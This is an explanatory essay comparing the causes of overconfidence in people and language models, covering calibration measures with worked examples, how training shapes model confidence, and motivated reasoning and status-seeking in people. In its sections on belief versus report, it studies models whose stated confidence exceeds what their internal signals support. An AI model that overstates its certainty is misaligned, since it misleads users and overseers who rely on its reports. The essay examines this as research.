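# Different causes of overconfidence in humans and in language models

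## What overconfidence is and how it is measured in people and models

Overconfidence is confidence that exceeds accuracy. Someone who feels 90% sure of every answer on a test and gets 70% of them right is overconfident by 20 percentage points. Psychologists have documented overconfidence in people since at least the 1960s, and researchers have more recently found it in large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, put six sets of questions to eleven models released in 2024 and 2025. The models' average confidence in their chosen answers was 88%, but only 79% of those answers were right. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, found that people were about as accurate as the more advanced models of the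 time but far less overconfident.

It is harder to say whether the newest models behave the same way, because their developers rarely publish figures comparing confidence with accuracy. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) reviews the public reports on nine model releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and finds no such comparison in any of them.

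Suppose someone asks a person and a language model whether Rome or New York is farther north. Both answer New York with 95% confidence, but Rome is farther north by about one degree of latitude. They may be overconfident for different reasons. The person may picture Rome as warm and therefore southern, or she may be a travel writer who privately has doubts but hates to look ignorant. The model may have learned its tone from text whose writers seldom admit doubt, or from raters who preferred firm answers. Anyone who wants to correct the overconfidence has to know its cause. Telling the travel writer that her answer is private might lower her stated confidence, but it wouldn't help someone who really believes Rome is farther south.

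One wrong answer given with 95% confidence doesn't establish overconfidence. A well-calibrated person will still be wrong about one in twenty times at that confidence level, so every measure below requires a set of answers.

### Three errors under one name

*The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) distinguishes three things that psychologists had been calling overconfidence. Suppose a hundred students take a ten-question quiz and average 5 right. Each student then estimates her own score, and the estimates average 6. This is overestimation, or thinking you did better than you did. Each student also estimates the score of a randomly chosen classmate, and those estimates average 5. On average, then, students place themselves one point above their classmates, which is overplacement, or thinking you are better than others when you are not. Finally, each student gives a range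 of scores that she is 90% sure contains her own. If only 70 of the hundred ranges do, the students also show overprecision, or being too sure that their beliefs are accurate. A student can be overprecise whether she estimates a low score or a high one.

Overestimation, overplacement and overprecision need not go together. Moore and Healy had 82 people take 18 ten-question quizzes each. On the hard quizzes, where the average score was 0.71, participants overestimated their scores by 0.79 points but underplaced themselves by 1.36 points relative to a randomly chosen earlier participant. On the easy quizzes, where the average was 8.86, they underestimated their scores by 0.22 points but overplaced themselves by 0.48. The reversal in self-estimates is an instance of the hard-easy effect, in which people are overconfident on hard questions and less overconfident, or underconfident, on easy ones.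 Participants were overprecise at every level of difficulty. The ranges they gave with 90.5% confidence contained the true score 73.1% of the time.

These ideas need some adapting to apply to models. For overplacement, it isn't obvious whom a model should compare itself with. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025) had models answer questions and rate their confidence in the role of an expert, a layman or a randomly chosen person. This compares a model with its own impersonations, which is a fairly weak substitute for comparing itself with anyone else. The latest evidence on overestimation comes from a quick experiment in *LLMs don’t know who they are* (Variengien, 2026), in which recent models underestimated their own general capabilities. A model could well be overconfident in single answers while underestimating its overall ability.

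Most studies cannot distinguish overestimating one's performance from being too certain of one's beliefs, because they ask only how sure people are that a particular answer is correct. By Moore and Healy's count, about 74% of the studies of overestimation in people used this method. One classic item asked whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone, and then asked for the probability, between 50% and 100%, that the chosen answer was correct. A person who says 95% when 70% is warranted has overestimated her chance of success on the item and is also too certain of her belief. These are the same error here, so no analysis of the number can separate them. Separating them requires a measure on which a respondent can show one without the other, for instance by being far too sure that she did badly. A two-option question doesn't allow this, because being sure that "precious stone" is wrong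 means being sure that "liqueur" is right.

Researchers can separate overestimation from overprecision by asking people to estimate their total score and say how certain they are of that estimate. A student who is convinced she failed an exam that she passed is overprecise but underestimates herself. Michael and colleagues, including Moore, acknowledge that their single-item figures for models mix the two errors. Moore has since had people and models play the same survey-guessing game and then estimate their own and others' scores, a design described in *Overconfidence in people and Large Language Models* (Social Science Prediction Platform, 2026). For most of the existing evidence on models, though, "overconfidence" can only mean average confidence minus average accuracy.

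### Ten answers and what to compute from them

Suppose a person or a model answers ten multiple-choice questions with the results below. The Rome question is number 4. The last column is the squared difference between the confidence, written as a fraction, and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

| Question | Confidence | Outcome | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | right | 0.0025 |
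| 2 | 95% | right | 0.0025 |
| 3 | 95% | right | 0.0025 |
| 4 | 95% | wrong | 0.9025 |
| 5 | 75% | right | 0.0625 |
| 6 | 75% | right | 0.0625 |
| 7 | 75% | wrong | 0.5625 |
| 8 | 75% | wrong | 0.5625 |
| 9 | 40% | right | 0.3600 |
| 10 | 40% | wrong | 0.1600 |

Average confidence is 76% and accuracy is 60%, so overconfidence is 16 percentage points.

**Calibration** is the match between confidence and accuracy: of answers given 80% confidence, 80% should be right. Here the answers at 95% are right 75% of the time, those at 75% half the time, and those at 40% also half the time. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of these gaps, each weighted by its group's share of the answers:

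ECE = 0.4 × |0.75 − 0.95| + 0.4 × |0.50 − 0.75| + 0.2 × |0.50 − 0.40| = 0.20

This is higher than 16 points because the two answers at 40% were underconfident. They offset some of the excess confidence in the plain average, but ECE counts every gap as positive. ECE alone therefore doesn't show whether answers were overconfident or underconfident. With thousands of answers, researchers sort them into bins by confidence, often ten of equal width, and the choice of bins somewhat affects the result. Scale AI, which runs the leaderboard for the 2,500-question benchmark Humanity's Last Exam, uses models' stated confidence to compute a variant that squares the gaps, averages them and takes the square root.

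**Discrimination** is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, regardless of its average level. The usual measure is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that, when one right answer and one wrong answer are drawn at random, the right one has the higher confidence. AUROC is the share of these bets you would win, counting a tie as half a win, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The table contains 6 × 4 = 24 such pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 11 of them and ties in 8, so AUROC is (11 + 4)/24 = 0.625.

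The **Brier score** is the mean of the last column, 0.268, and lower is better. Three confident wrong answers account for most of the column's total, and Question 4 alone accounts for a third.

The Brier score has a property that ECE lacks: it is a proper scoring rule, a score whose expected value is best when the forecaster reports the probability she believes. The proof is short. Someone who thinks her answer has probability p of being right, and who reports r, expects a score of

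p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = p(1 − p) + (r − p)²

Her report doesn't affect p(1 − p), and the other term is zero only when r equals p. If she believes 60%, her expected penalty is 0.24 if she reports 60% and 0.3625 if she reports 95%. Moore and Healy paid their participants using a related rule that covered all eleven possible quiz scores. Participants earned $2 if they put full certainty on the true score and nothing if they put it on a wrong one.

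ECE offers no such protection. Suppose the respondent reports 60% confidence, her average accuracy, in every answer regardless of the question. All her answers then fall into one group whose confidence and accuracy are both 60%, so her ECE is zero.

| Measure | Confidence as first given | 60% on every answer |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence | 16 points | 0 |
| ECE | 0.20 | 0 |
| AUROC | 0.625 | 0.5 |
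| Brier score | 0.268 | 0.240 |

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) warn about this case in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*. Calibration is perfect, but the confidence is useless for deciding which answers to check. The constant also has a better (lower) Brier score, which depends on both calibration and discrimination, because this respondent's excess confidence raised her score more than her modest discrimination lowered it. Her score equals the constant's 0.240, plus 0.043 for miscalibration, minus 0.015 for telling answers apart. If she kept her groups but relabeled 95% as 75% and both lower levels as 50%, her ECE would be zero and her Brier score would be 0.225, better than the constant's.

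The same problem occurs in real models. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compares three ways of extracting confidence. Their expected calibration errors (ECEs) were 0.036, 0.037 and 0.043, which are too close to rank the methods. But a consensus measure of the model's behavior scored more than twice as high as the model's stated confidence at separating correct from incorrect answers.

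### How developers train a language model

A model handles text in tokens, pieces about as long as a short word or part of a word. In the first stage of training, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token at each point in a very large body of text. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The standard penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability, which is also a proper scoring rule. The result is a base model, which continues text but does not consistently respond to questions with answers.

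Developers then tune the model on dialogues. The model is still trained to predict text, but the text now consists of requests followed by replies that people or other models wrote as good examples.

Tuning on human preferences is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters compare replies to the same request and pick the better one. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, which scores new replies, and then adjust the assistant to make high-scoring replies more likely.

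In reinforcement learning on checkable answers, a program replaces the raters. The model makes many attempts at a math problem with a known solution, or at code that has to pass tests. In the basic version Wang and colleagues describe, the reward depends only on whether the answer is correct, and training makes the successful attempts more likely.

Developers combine and repeat these stages in various ways, and "tuned model" here means any model trained beyond the first stage. Overconfidence can arise at each stage. According to Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, base models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and tuning on dialogues and preferences worsens their calibration even when accuracy improves. Later training is therefore a possible cause of overconfidence, but so is the first stage, since a base model with well-calibrated probabilities over the letters A to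 D may still have picked up human habits of sounding certain.

### Two readings of a model's confidence

That last possibility arises because a model's confidence can mean at least two things. Token probability is the probability a model assigns internally to the next token, or piece of text. The probability of a longer answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If "New" gets 0.9 and "York" then gets 0.8, the answer gets 0.72. Researchers often take the geometric mean instead (here about 0.85) so that long answers don't score low merely for being long. Stated confidence is the probability or phrase a model gives when asked how sure it is. The model generates a reply such as "95%" token by token, as it does any other text.

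Neither token probability nor stated confidence is a pure measure of the chance that an answer is right. A token probability applies to one particular wording, and a correct answer may have several. It also depends heavily on the preceding text. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) held the answers of five open models fixed across four question sets and changed only the text before them. The average token score was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the original prompt, which had asked for a guess and a probability. The same answers looked underconfident in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and question set after the bare question, and overconfident in all 20 after the original prompt. A claim that token probabilities are better or worse calibrated than stated confidence therefore means little unless the researcher reports what text preceded the answers.

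Stated confidence is often rounded. The chat models that Michael and colleagues tested on a life-expectancy task gave a multiple of 5% in 91.4% of their replies, as people tend to do. Still, stated confidence is what users see, and for many commercial models it is the only measure of confidence that outsiders can get.

### Error in belief and error in report

A person who says she is 95% confident may believe it, or she may be only 60% confident and exaggerate to avoid losing clients. Both errors look the same in the data, but incentives can help to separate them. If people answer privately and are paid by a proper scoring rule, those who were exaggerating should lower their stated confidence to match their beliefs. Moore and Healy's participants had that kind of incentive and were still overprecise. This points to inflated belief, at least about quiz scores, though a couple of dollars may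 not have been enough to motivate everyone.

For a model the distinction is less clear, because nobody has settled what would count as its belief. Researchers can examine a model's internal activity with a probe, a simple statistical model trained to predict from that activity whether an answer is right. Agolli (2026), in *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, cites a comparison in which a probe reached an AUROC of 0.85 on one model's answers, while the model's own verdict on them reached 0.74. He cautions that a successful probe shows only that the system contains the information. The system may not use that information when deciding whether to keep an answer, and the information may not be available when the system assesses itself.

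Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, argue that models have information about their own accuracy but fail to report it when they generate a confidence figure. In three small open models, they found one direction of internal activity that tracked accuracy and another, nearly perpendicular to it, that tracked stated confidence. When they used the accuracy signal to steer stated confidence, calibration improved four- to sevenfold. The near-perpendicular directions support their interpretation but don't prove it, because predictions based on two such directions can still be correlated.

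Other evidence fits that picture less well. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) studied mainly Google's Gemma 3 27B and found that the model forms a confidence signal while answering, before any request for one, and retrieves it later. Transplanting the signal from a low-confidence case into a high-confidence case lowered the stated confidence, even though the question and answer stayed the same. The signal also explained variation in stated confidence that token probabilities could not. So at least in this model, stated confidence draws on a real evaluation of the answer. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), a probe of internal activity separated right answers from wrong ones only modestly (AUROC 0.59), no better than the model's own confidence did (0.62), so there was little hidden knowledge for the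 model to misreport.

The most workable definition separates errors of belief from errors of report by the internal signal that governs a model's choices, such as whether to answer or abstain. If that signal is too high, the error is one of belief, or of the nearest thing a model has to belief. If the signal is about right but the stated confidence is higher, the error is one of report, and training could bring the stated figure into line with the better information already in the model. With an error of belief, the model may have no better information to draw on. Someone could still relabel every 95% as 75%, as in the table, but the wrong answer about Rome would still have the same stated confidence as the right answers beside it.

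## Self-image, motivated reasoning and reputation in people

Two motives might make people more confident than their accuracy warrants. The private motive is that thinking you are clever feels good and may keep you working. The social motive is that confident people impress others. The private motive produces errors of belief, since a figure you know you have inflated gives you little comfort. The social motive can produce errors of report, as when the travel writer hides her doubts about Rome. It can also change what she believes, if she convinces herself in order to be more convincing.

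### How a wish can affect a belief

In motivated reasoning, a person's wishes help determine the conclusion. *Is motivated memory (just) a matter of mood?* (Prati and Saucet, 2025) summarizes the psychologist Ziva Kunda's 1990 account, in which people want to be accurate but also want to reach particular conclusions, and the two wishes conflict. Hardly anyone can simply decide to believe that she is brilliant, so people who want a flattering conclusion have to find support for it in the evidence. A student who hopes she is good at math can seek feedback where she expects praise, give a good result more weight than a bad one, or remember it for longer, without necessarily seeing any of these steps as dishonest.

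Accurate beliefs usually lead to better decisions, so it isn't obvious why anyone would reason like this. One explanation is that flattering beliefs are pleasant in themselves. The economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole proposed another in 2002. Suppose a student learns today that she did badly on a test, and next month she must decide whether to start a demanding course. She has weak self-control, and if she remembers the result she may give up even though persisting would be worthwhile. She therefore has a reason now to keep the bad news from her future self. In Bénabou and Tirole's model, she can, with some effort, change the chance that she will remember it. They had in mind ordinary behavior, such as going over good news repeatedly or avoiding reminders of bad news, rather than deleting memories at will.

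Selective memory makes someone overconfident only if she fails to allow for it. Suppose she has five good results and five bad ones, and remembers all the good ones but only three of the bad. Then 63% of the results she remembers are good. If she knew she tended to forget failures, she could correct for the missing two. The economist Conlon tested whether people make this correction. His participants chose which of their experiences to rehearse, and rehearsal had large effects on what they could recall a week later. They treated what they remembered as representative of all their experiences, even when he paid them to form accurate beliefs about the full set.

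Conlon's participants also chose what to rehearse because they liked thinking about pleasant things, without regard to how this would later distort their beliefs. A preference can therefore bias people's beliefs without their intending it, although the resulting bias looks the same as if they had hidden bad news from their future selves.

### Giving good news more weight

Surveys of how people rate themselves can't establish that people are motivated to think well of themselves. In one well-known survey, 88% of American drivers considered themselves safer than the median driver, but *Managing Self-Confidence* (Mobius, Niederle and colleagues, 2011) points out that unbiased people could produce a similar pattern. If half of all drivers are unsafe, and only unsafe drivers have accidents, then all drivers who haven't had an accident, including the unsafe ones who have been lucky, have reason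 to think they are safer than average. To find a bias, researchers need to track how people's beliefs change as they receive evidence of known quality.

Mobius and colleagues gave undergraduates a four-minute IQ test and asked each student to estimate the probability that she had scored in the top half. Each student then received four reports on whether she had, and gave a new estimate after each one. Students were told that each report was equally likely to come from a robot that always told the truth or one that answered at random, so a report was correct 75% of the time.

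The researchers paid students in a way that rewarded honest probabilities. Each student named the probability at which she would be indifferent between a lottery paying $3 with that probability and a bet paying $3 if her score was in the top half. The computer then drew a number between 0 and 100. If the number was higher than hers, she got a lottery with that percentage chance of winning $3. Otherwise, she got the bet on her score. Exaggerating lowers her expected winnings. If she believes she has a 60% chance of being in the top half but says 80%, and the computer draws 70, she gets a bet she thinks she has a 60% chance of winning instead of a lottery with a 70% chance.

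Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, gives the correct response to each report. Students in the top half receive a "top" report three times as often as students in the bottom half do. A "top" report should therefore triple a student's odds of being in the top half, and a "bottom" report should cut them to a third. In the main sample of 656 students, a "top" report multiplied the odds by only about 1.5 on average, and a "bottom" report multiplied them by about 0.72. For a student who starts at 50%, these estimates imply the following beliefs:

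| Reports received | Bayes' rule | Average student |
|---|---|---|
| One "top" | 75% | 60% |
| One "bottom" | 25% | 42% |
| Two of each | 50% | 54% |

The last row assumes that earlier beliefs carry over in full, which roughly matches the data. Confidence actually rose by 4.8 percentage points among the 224 students who received two reports of each kind, even though they had learned nothing about their scores.

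Students therefore underreacted to all news, and more so to bad news. Underreaction alone leaves students in the bottom half overconfident and students in the top half underconfident. Giving more weight to good news than to bad news raises everyone's confidence.

Mobius and colleagues explain both biases by a trade-off between enjoying a belief and acting on it. Someone who favors good news feels clever, but her confidence may rise so much that she attempts things she is bad at. If she also responds weakly to all news, her confidence stays fairly high and is less likely to lead her into harmful mistakes. The model also implies that people with low confidence will avoid clear feedback. About 10% of the students would have paid not to learn exactly how they had done, and the less confident were more likely to be among them.

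Poor reasoning about probabilities could cause the same biases, so the researchers tested for this. Students who scored well on the IQ test were just as biased as those who scored badly. A month later, some of the students judged a robot's performance from the same kind of reports. They responded about twice as strongly to reports about the robot as to reports about themselves.

This comparison with the robot is the most direct evidence for a motive, but it is rather thin. It uses 160 changes of belief, eight per person, so it covers only 20 people. In that group, students' responses to good and bad news about themselves didn't differ significantly, so the result mostly concerns underreaction. The researchers had also excluded anyone who ever revised a belief in the wrong direction or never revised one. When they put these people back, the difference between self and robot disappeared. Still,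 in the version of *Managing Self-Confidence* published in 2022, which covers a series of experiments, both biases are again substantially weaker when self-image is not at stake.

The payment method also has a weakness, which *Belief Elicitation When More Than Money Matters* examines. The method assumes that students care only about their chance of winning the money. A student who likes betting on herself will state a higher probability than she believes. That would inflate her stated confidence throughout, but it wouldn't easily explain why confidence rose after two good and two bad reports.

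Other experiments have produced mixed results on whether people favor good news at all. Coutts (2025), in *Good news and bad news are still news*, compared how people updated beliefs about their own performance, about events with money at stake, and about events that didn't matter to them. He found no difference between the neutral events and the other two settings, where news could be good or bad. In *Belief updating*, an experiment in which only money was at stake, people weighed good and bad news about equally and came close to following Bayes' rule. Kozakiewicz (2024), in *Belief-Based Utility and Signal Interpretation*, notes that findings conflict even on the direction of the bias. Her own experiment found a strong bias toward good news, and a control condition suggested that the feelings the news produced were the cause.

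Some of the disagreement may come from whether participants expected to learn their true results. Batmanov and Grigoryeva rechecked an experiment that varied whether people expected to find out their IQ test scores. Participants favored good news only when they did not expect to find out, and otherwise treated good and bad news alike. The result held up when they excluded people who had made basic errors in updating their beliefs. It fits the private motive well, since a flattering belief is worth less if it will soon be proved wrong.

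### Forgetting bad feedback

People might accept bad news about themselves at first but later stop taking it into account. The economist Florian Zimmermann tested this in an experiment published in 2020. His participants took an IQ test and then learned whether they had ranked above or below each of three people from their comparison group. Negative feedback lowered their confidence at first, but the effect faded over the following month, while the effect of positive feedback lasted. Participants were also worse at recalling negative feedback than positive feedback. When Zimmermann offered a much larger reward for correct recall, they remembered the negative feedback better, so they still had at least some of it in memory.

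Prati and Saucet repeated the experiment to test whether mood, rather than a need to protect self-image, could explain why people forget bad feedback. People in a good mood recall pleasant information more easily, and most people are in a fairly good mood most of the time. A month after the test, 294 participants in Lyon watched film clips before trying to recall their feedback. Some saw French comedies, some saw neutral scenes, and the rest saw excerpts from *American History X* and *Schindler's List*. If mood were the cause, the last group should have recalled bad feedback better than good, but they still recalled good feedback better. People with relatively low mood in a survey of 753 American adults, who had received their feedback about ten days earlier, also recalled good feedback better.

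Prati and Saucet say that ruling out mood doesn't prove that people forget because they want to. Guessing could also produce some of the gap. Someone who has forgotten her result and guesses from her generally good opinion of herself will be right more often if the result was good. Zimmermann let people answer that they didn't recall, which should reduce guessing but may not eliminate it. In another experiment that Prati and Saucet describe, participants sometimes claimed, months after an IQ test, to have solved puzzles they had never seen, which is harder to explain by forgetting alone.

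Evidence from outside the laboratory also links memory to overconfidence. *Persistent Overconfidence and Biased Memory* (Huffman, Raymond and Shvets, 2022) studied managers who competed repeatedly for substantial rewards and learned their relative performance each time. The managers stayed overconfident about their future results and remembered their past results as better than they were. Those who misremembered their results in this way also tended to be more overconfident.

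Investors also tend to remember their returns as better than they were. Walters and Fernbach (2021), in *Investor memory of past performance is positively biased and predicts overconfidence*, asked 411 American investors to recall the returns on the two stocks that had affected their portfolios most in 2019, and then to look the returns up. On average, they recalled a return of 44.1% on the first stock, when the actual figure was 39.8%, and 40.6% on the second, when it was 33.5%. They expected to beat the market by an average of 13 percentage points over the next year. Investors whose memories were one standard deviation more flattering than average expected to beat it by about 21 points.

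Tests of memory have not all given the same result. In *A (dynamic) investigation of stereotypes, belief‐updating, and behavior*, Coffman, Ugalde Araya and Zafar gave people feedback on their verbal and math skills, measured their beliefs and choices again a week later, and concluded that motivated reasoning did not explain the results well. Overall, the evidence for selective memory seems stronger than the evidence that people weigh good news more heavily when they hear it, partly because it includes managers and investors with real money involved. Much of the evidence for selective memory would also fit Conlon's explanation that people dwell on what they enjoy and don't notice the consequences.

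### Confidence as a way to impress others

The social explanation for overconfidence assumes that other people can't observe ability directly, so they judge it partly by confidence, and that those who seem able gain status and influence. It also assumes that pretending is risky, because a person who doesn't believe her own claims may hesitate or contradict herself. Mark Twain thought that a man who can't deceive himself probably won't deceive anyone else. If he was right, people are more convincing when they believe what they claim.

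Anderson, Brion and colleagues (2012), in *A status-enhancement account of overconfidence*, tested several links in this chain. In three of their six studies, people who were overconfident about their abilities gained higher status in both brief and longer-lasting groups. A fourth study traced the effect to behavior that made overconfident people appear competent. These results don't show that people are overconfident in order to gain status, so the last two studies measured and manipulated the desire for status, and found that it increased overconfidence.

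A recent replication supports part of this. *Desire for status is positively associated with overconfidence* (2026), a registered report with methods and predictions set in advance, found that people who wanted status more were more likely to overrate their performance relative to others. For each standard deviation increase in the desire for status, overconfidence was about a fifth of a standard deviation higher, or nearly a third when that desire was measured another way. Participants were then placed in either a competitive or a cooperative group. Competition made people want status more, and those who wanted status more were more overconfident, but competition had no direct effect on overconfidence. The desire for status may well matter, but changing the setting didn't measurably change the bias.

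In the early status studies, group members were unlikely to discover how good overconfident people really were. *When overconfidence is revealed to others* (Kennedy and colleagues, 2013) examined what happens when they do, and found that they still viewed the overconfident people positively. If that is typical, exposure alone gives people little reason to be more modest. Groups might react differently when someone's overconfidence has cost them money.

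Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2020) tested more directly whether people change their own beliefs in order to persuade others. They rewarded some participants for convincing others that they had done well on a test, and others for judging their own performance accurately. The participants rewarded for persuading became more confident. When they could gather information about their performance, they searched in ways that made positive feedback more likely. Their added confidence also made them more persuasive. The biased search suggests that people preparing for an audience may change their beliefs as well as their claims, because someone who only planned to bluff could claim a high score without gathering flattering evidence first.

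### The case against motive as a general explanation

People's wish to think well of themselves can bias their self-assessments most when the claim is vague. Nearly anyone can be a better driver than average by their own definition, because one person can count caution as good driving and another can count quick reflexes. Logg, Haran and Moore (2018), in *Is overconfidence a motivated bias?*, therefore separate two measures that researchers had often treated as the same. The first is a general claim to be better than average. The second is overplacement, which compares the rank people claim with the rank they have earned.

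Logg and colleagues ran six experiments and found that motivation inflated people's claims to be better than average. But this effect shrank or disappeared overall when the researchers made the standard of assessment more specific or defined the trait more clearly. Task difficulty had a more consistent influence, both for desirable traits, which can be easy or hard to possess, and for math and logic problems. In the last experiment, people used a trait's vagueness to define it in their own ways, so each could be better than others by their own definition.

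If a cautious driver and a fast one each claim to be above average, both may be right by their own definition of good driving. Motive may influence which definition each chooses, but neither has to be mistaken about her driving. Logg and colleagues conclude that earlier research may have exaggerated the role of motivation by relying on vague traits and vague comparisons. *When good = better than average* reports that people show larger biases when researchers ask them to compare themselves with others directly than when researchers ask for the two ratings separately and subtract. A wish to be superior should affect both measures, so part of the effect must come from how people answer comparative questions. The same is true of worse-than-average effects, which a wish to be superior would not explain.

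Of the three forms of overconfidence, the motive account best explains overplacement, especially on vague and desirable traits. The status studies also concern how people rank themselves against others. But the account has trouble explaining why Moore and Healy's participants placed themselves below others on hard quizzes. Self-flattery predicts the opposite, because someone who wanted to feel superior should want it at least as much after a hard quiz as after an easy one.

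Vanity explains overestimation less well. People underestimated their performance on the easy quizzes instead, and it is hard to see why vanity would disappear whenever people do well. Selective memory could still explain overestimation that builds up over years, as the managers' may have.

Motives explain overprecision less well than they explain other forms of overconfidence. A student who is certain she scored between 1 and 2 out of 10 may be far too sure of herself, but the belief hardly flatters her. Audiences might reward exact-sounding claims, which could explain some overprecision in public forecasts. That wouldn't explain why Moore and Healy's participants were overprecise when their pay depended on accuracy.

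Moore co-authored both the experiments by Logg and colleagues and the 2012 status studies. Both sets of findings can be right. Overconfidence can win status, and the desire for status can increase overconfidence somewhat, while most overconfidence in answers to factual questions has some other cause.

### How well the remedies work

If motive causes overconfidence, paying people for accuracy should make them better calibrated. Payment does remove the reason to exaggerate knowingly, and in Zimmermann's experiment a larger reward brought back some of the feedback that people had seemed to forget. It does much less for a bias that has already shaped someone's beliefs. Mobius and colleagues paid students for honest probabilities, but the students still lost 36% of what they could have gained by using the reports well, because they updated in a biased way. In the published version, the researchers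 changed students' beliefs and observed who then chose to enter a competition. More biased and less biased students responded to the change in much the same way, which suggests that people can't undo their biases when they make decisions. Market incentives don't seem to work either. Kogan, Schneider and Weber (2021) found that biases in processing information were, if anything, stronger when there was a market.

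Telling people that they will soon learn the truth may work better than offering them a few dollars, based on the experiment that Batmanov and Grigoryeva rechecked. It also costs very little. For example, a firm could tell its analysts that it will later show them each forecast alongside the outcome. But this can only work if people are told before they interpret the evidence. The experiment also tested beliefs about intelligence, so the method may not help with beliefs that people have no stake in, such as one about latitude.

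Precise standards are the best supported remedy for inflated comparisons. For example, researchers can ask people how many accidents they have had compared with others their age, instead of whether they are good drivers. Experiments by Logg and colleagues suggest that this removes much of the inflation. However, precision does not prevent all overconfidence, since people answer even a precise question, such as whether Rome is farther north than New York, wrongly and with great confidence.

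Reminders work if people see them when they make the judgment. In another experiment, Walters and Fernbach asked investors to report important past trades, either from memory or by looking them up. Those who looked them up were less overconfident about beating the market and less inclined to trade often. By contrast, the managers studied by Huffman and colleagues had received feedback repeatedly and were still overconfident, so having received the information earlier was not enough. A good way to apply this would be to put a person's past record on the same page as the new forecast.

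The remaining option is to put less of a person's self-image or reputation at stake. The robot comparison suggests that people process news more accurately when it isn't about them, but that evidence is weak for the reasons above, and Coutts found no such difference. To lower the stakes for reputation, an employer could collect estimates privately before a meeting, so that people can admit their doubts. This probably won't help someone who has spent a week convincing herself that her sales pitch is true. The 2026 replication also gives little reason to expect that making a group more cooperative would help much.

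### What a system must have for these remedies to apply

Protecting a self-image requires having a lasting one and preferring it to be favorable. A language model that describes itself as capable may just be repeating a description from its training text. The motive account applies only if the model treats evidence about itself differently from equally good evidence about something else. Researchers could test this with the design that Mobius and colleagues used, giving a model reports of known reliability about its own score and about another model's. Variengien found that recent models underrate themselves, which doesn't look like vanity, but that finding doesn't show how they respond to bad news. If a model has no self-image to protect, lowering the stakes for its self-image wouldn't reduce its overconfidence.

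Selective forgetting requires a memory of past feedback, and a language model usually has none from earlier conversations. Its weights normally stay fixed while people use it, so a correction in one conversation doesn't reach the next unless someone stores it and supplies it again. Showing a model its past scores might still help, but the scores would usually be new information to it, so an improvement wouldn't show that it had been suppressing them.

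Paying for accuracy works only if whoever is being paid can gain from being accurate and has better information to fall back on. Promising a model money in a prompt does not pay it. The closer counterpart is the reward that developers use during training, which changes the model itself instead of giving it a reason to try harder on one question. Precise standards require the least, because they need only a question that can be read in several ways. They could therefore improve a model's answer to "Are you good at geography?" whether or not the model has any motive.

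The social motive requires an audience that rewards confidence, and human raters may be that audience during training. But the argument for self-deception may not apply to models. People benefit from believing their own claims because doubt tends to show in their voice or face, or in a slip under questioning. A model has no voice or face to control, and writing "95%" takes it no more effort when its internal confidence signal is low. Rewarding confidence could therefore inflate the confidence a model reports without changing that signal, unless raters also read its written reasoning and mark down any doubts they find there.

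## Causes of overconfidence that need no motive

Moore and Healy's participants were overprecise even when they were paid for accuracy and when certainty about a low score did not flatter them. Two explanations for such errors don't require a motive, so they could apply to language models as well as people. One is that confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy, and the other is that people and models fail to account for many of the ways they could be wrong.

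### How noise produces the hard-easy effect

Suppose someone takes a quiz with 200 easy questions and 200 hard ones. She gets 90% of the easy questions right and 60% of the hard ones. Nobody tells her which are which, and she judges a question's difficulty correctly only three times in four. She reports 90% confidence when a question feels easy and 60% when it feels hard. She has nothing to gain from the result and doesn't exaggerate.

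A quarter of the hard questions feel easy to her, so her average confidence on hard questions is 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 90% = 67.5%. The same calculation for the easy questions gives 82.5%.

| Questions | Average confidence | Accuracy | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 hard | 67.5% | 60% | 7.5 points |
| 200 easy | 82.5% | 90% | −7.5 points |
| All 400 | 75% | 75% | 0 |

Her accuracy drops by 30 points from the easy questions to the hard ones, but her confidence drops by only 15. This is the hard-easy effect, and its only cause here is that she misjudges how hard the questions are.

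She isn't overconfident over the whole quiz, but she would be if the researcher had picked mostly hard questions. With 300 hard questions and 100 easy ones, her average confidence would be about 71% and her accuracy 67.5%.

If we sort the same 400 answers by her confidence instead of by difficulty, her answers at 90% are right 82.5% of the time, so she looks overconfident when she is most sure. Yet on the easy questions, where she had a 90% chance of being right, her confidence averaged 82.5%, which looks like underconfidence. *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence* (Erev, Wallsten and Budescu, 1994) reanalyzed three studies and found both patterns in the same data. Earlier research that averaged people's stated probabilities at each level of objective probability had reported that they were too cautious, while research that averaged objective probabilities at each level of stated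 probability had reported that they were too extreme. The paper reproduced both results with a model in which people's judgments are correct except for random error.

The way researchers measure confidence can also create a hard-easy effect. Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, point out that on a two-option question the scale runs only from 50% to 100%. Random errors in reporting can therefore only lower the reported confidence of someone who feels certain, and only raise that of someone who is guessing. As a result, these errors lower average confidence on very easy questions and raise it on very hard ones.

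Another problem is that the comparison uses accuracy twice, as the measure of difficulty and as part of the overconfidence score. Suppose four people would each get 75% right in the long run, and all report 75% confidence. Because of luck in the choice of questions, two score 80% and two score 70%. The first two now look underconfident by 5 points and the other two overconfident by 5, though nobody's confidence was wrong.

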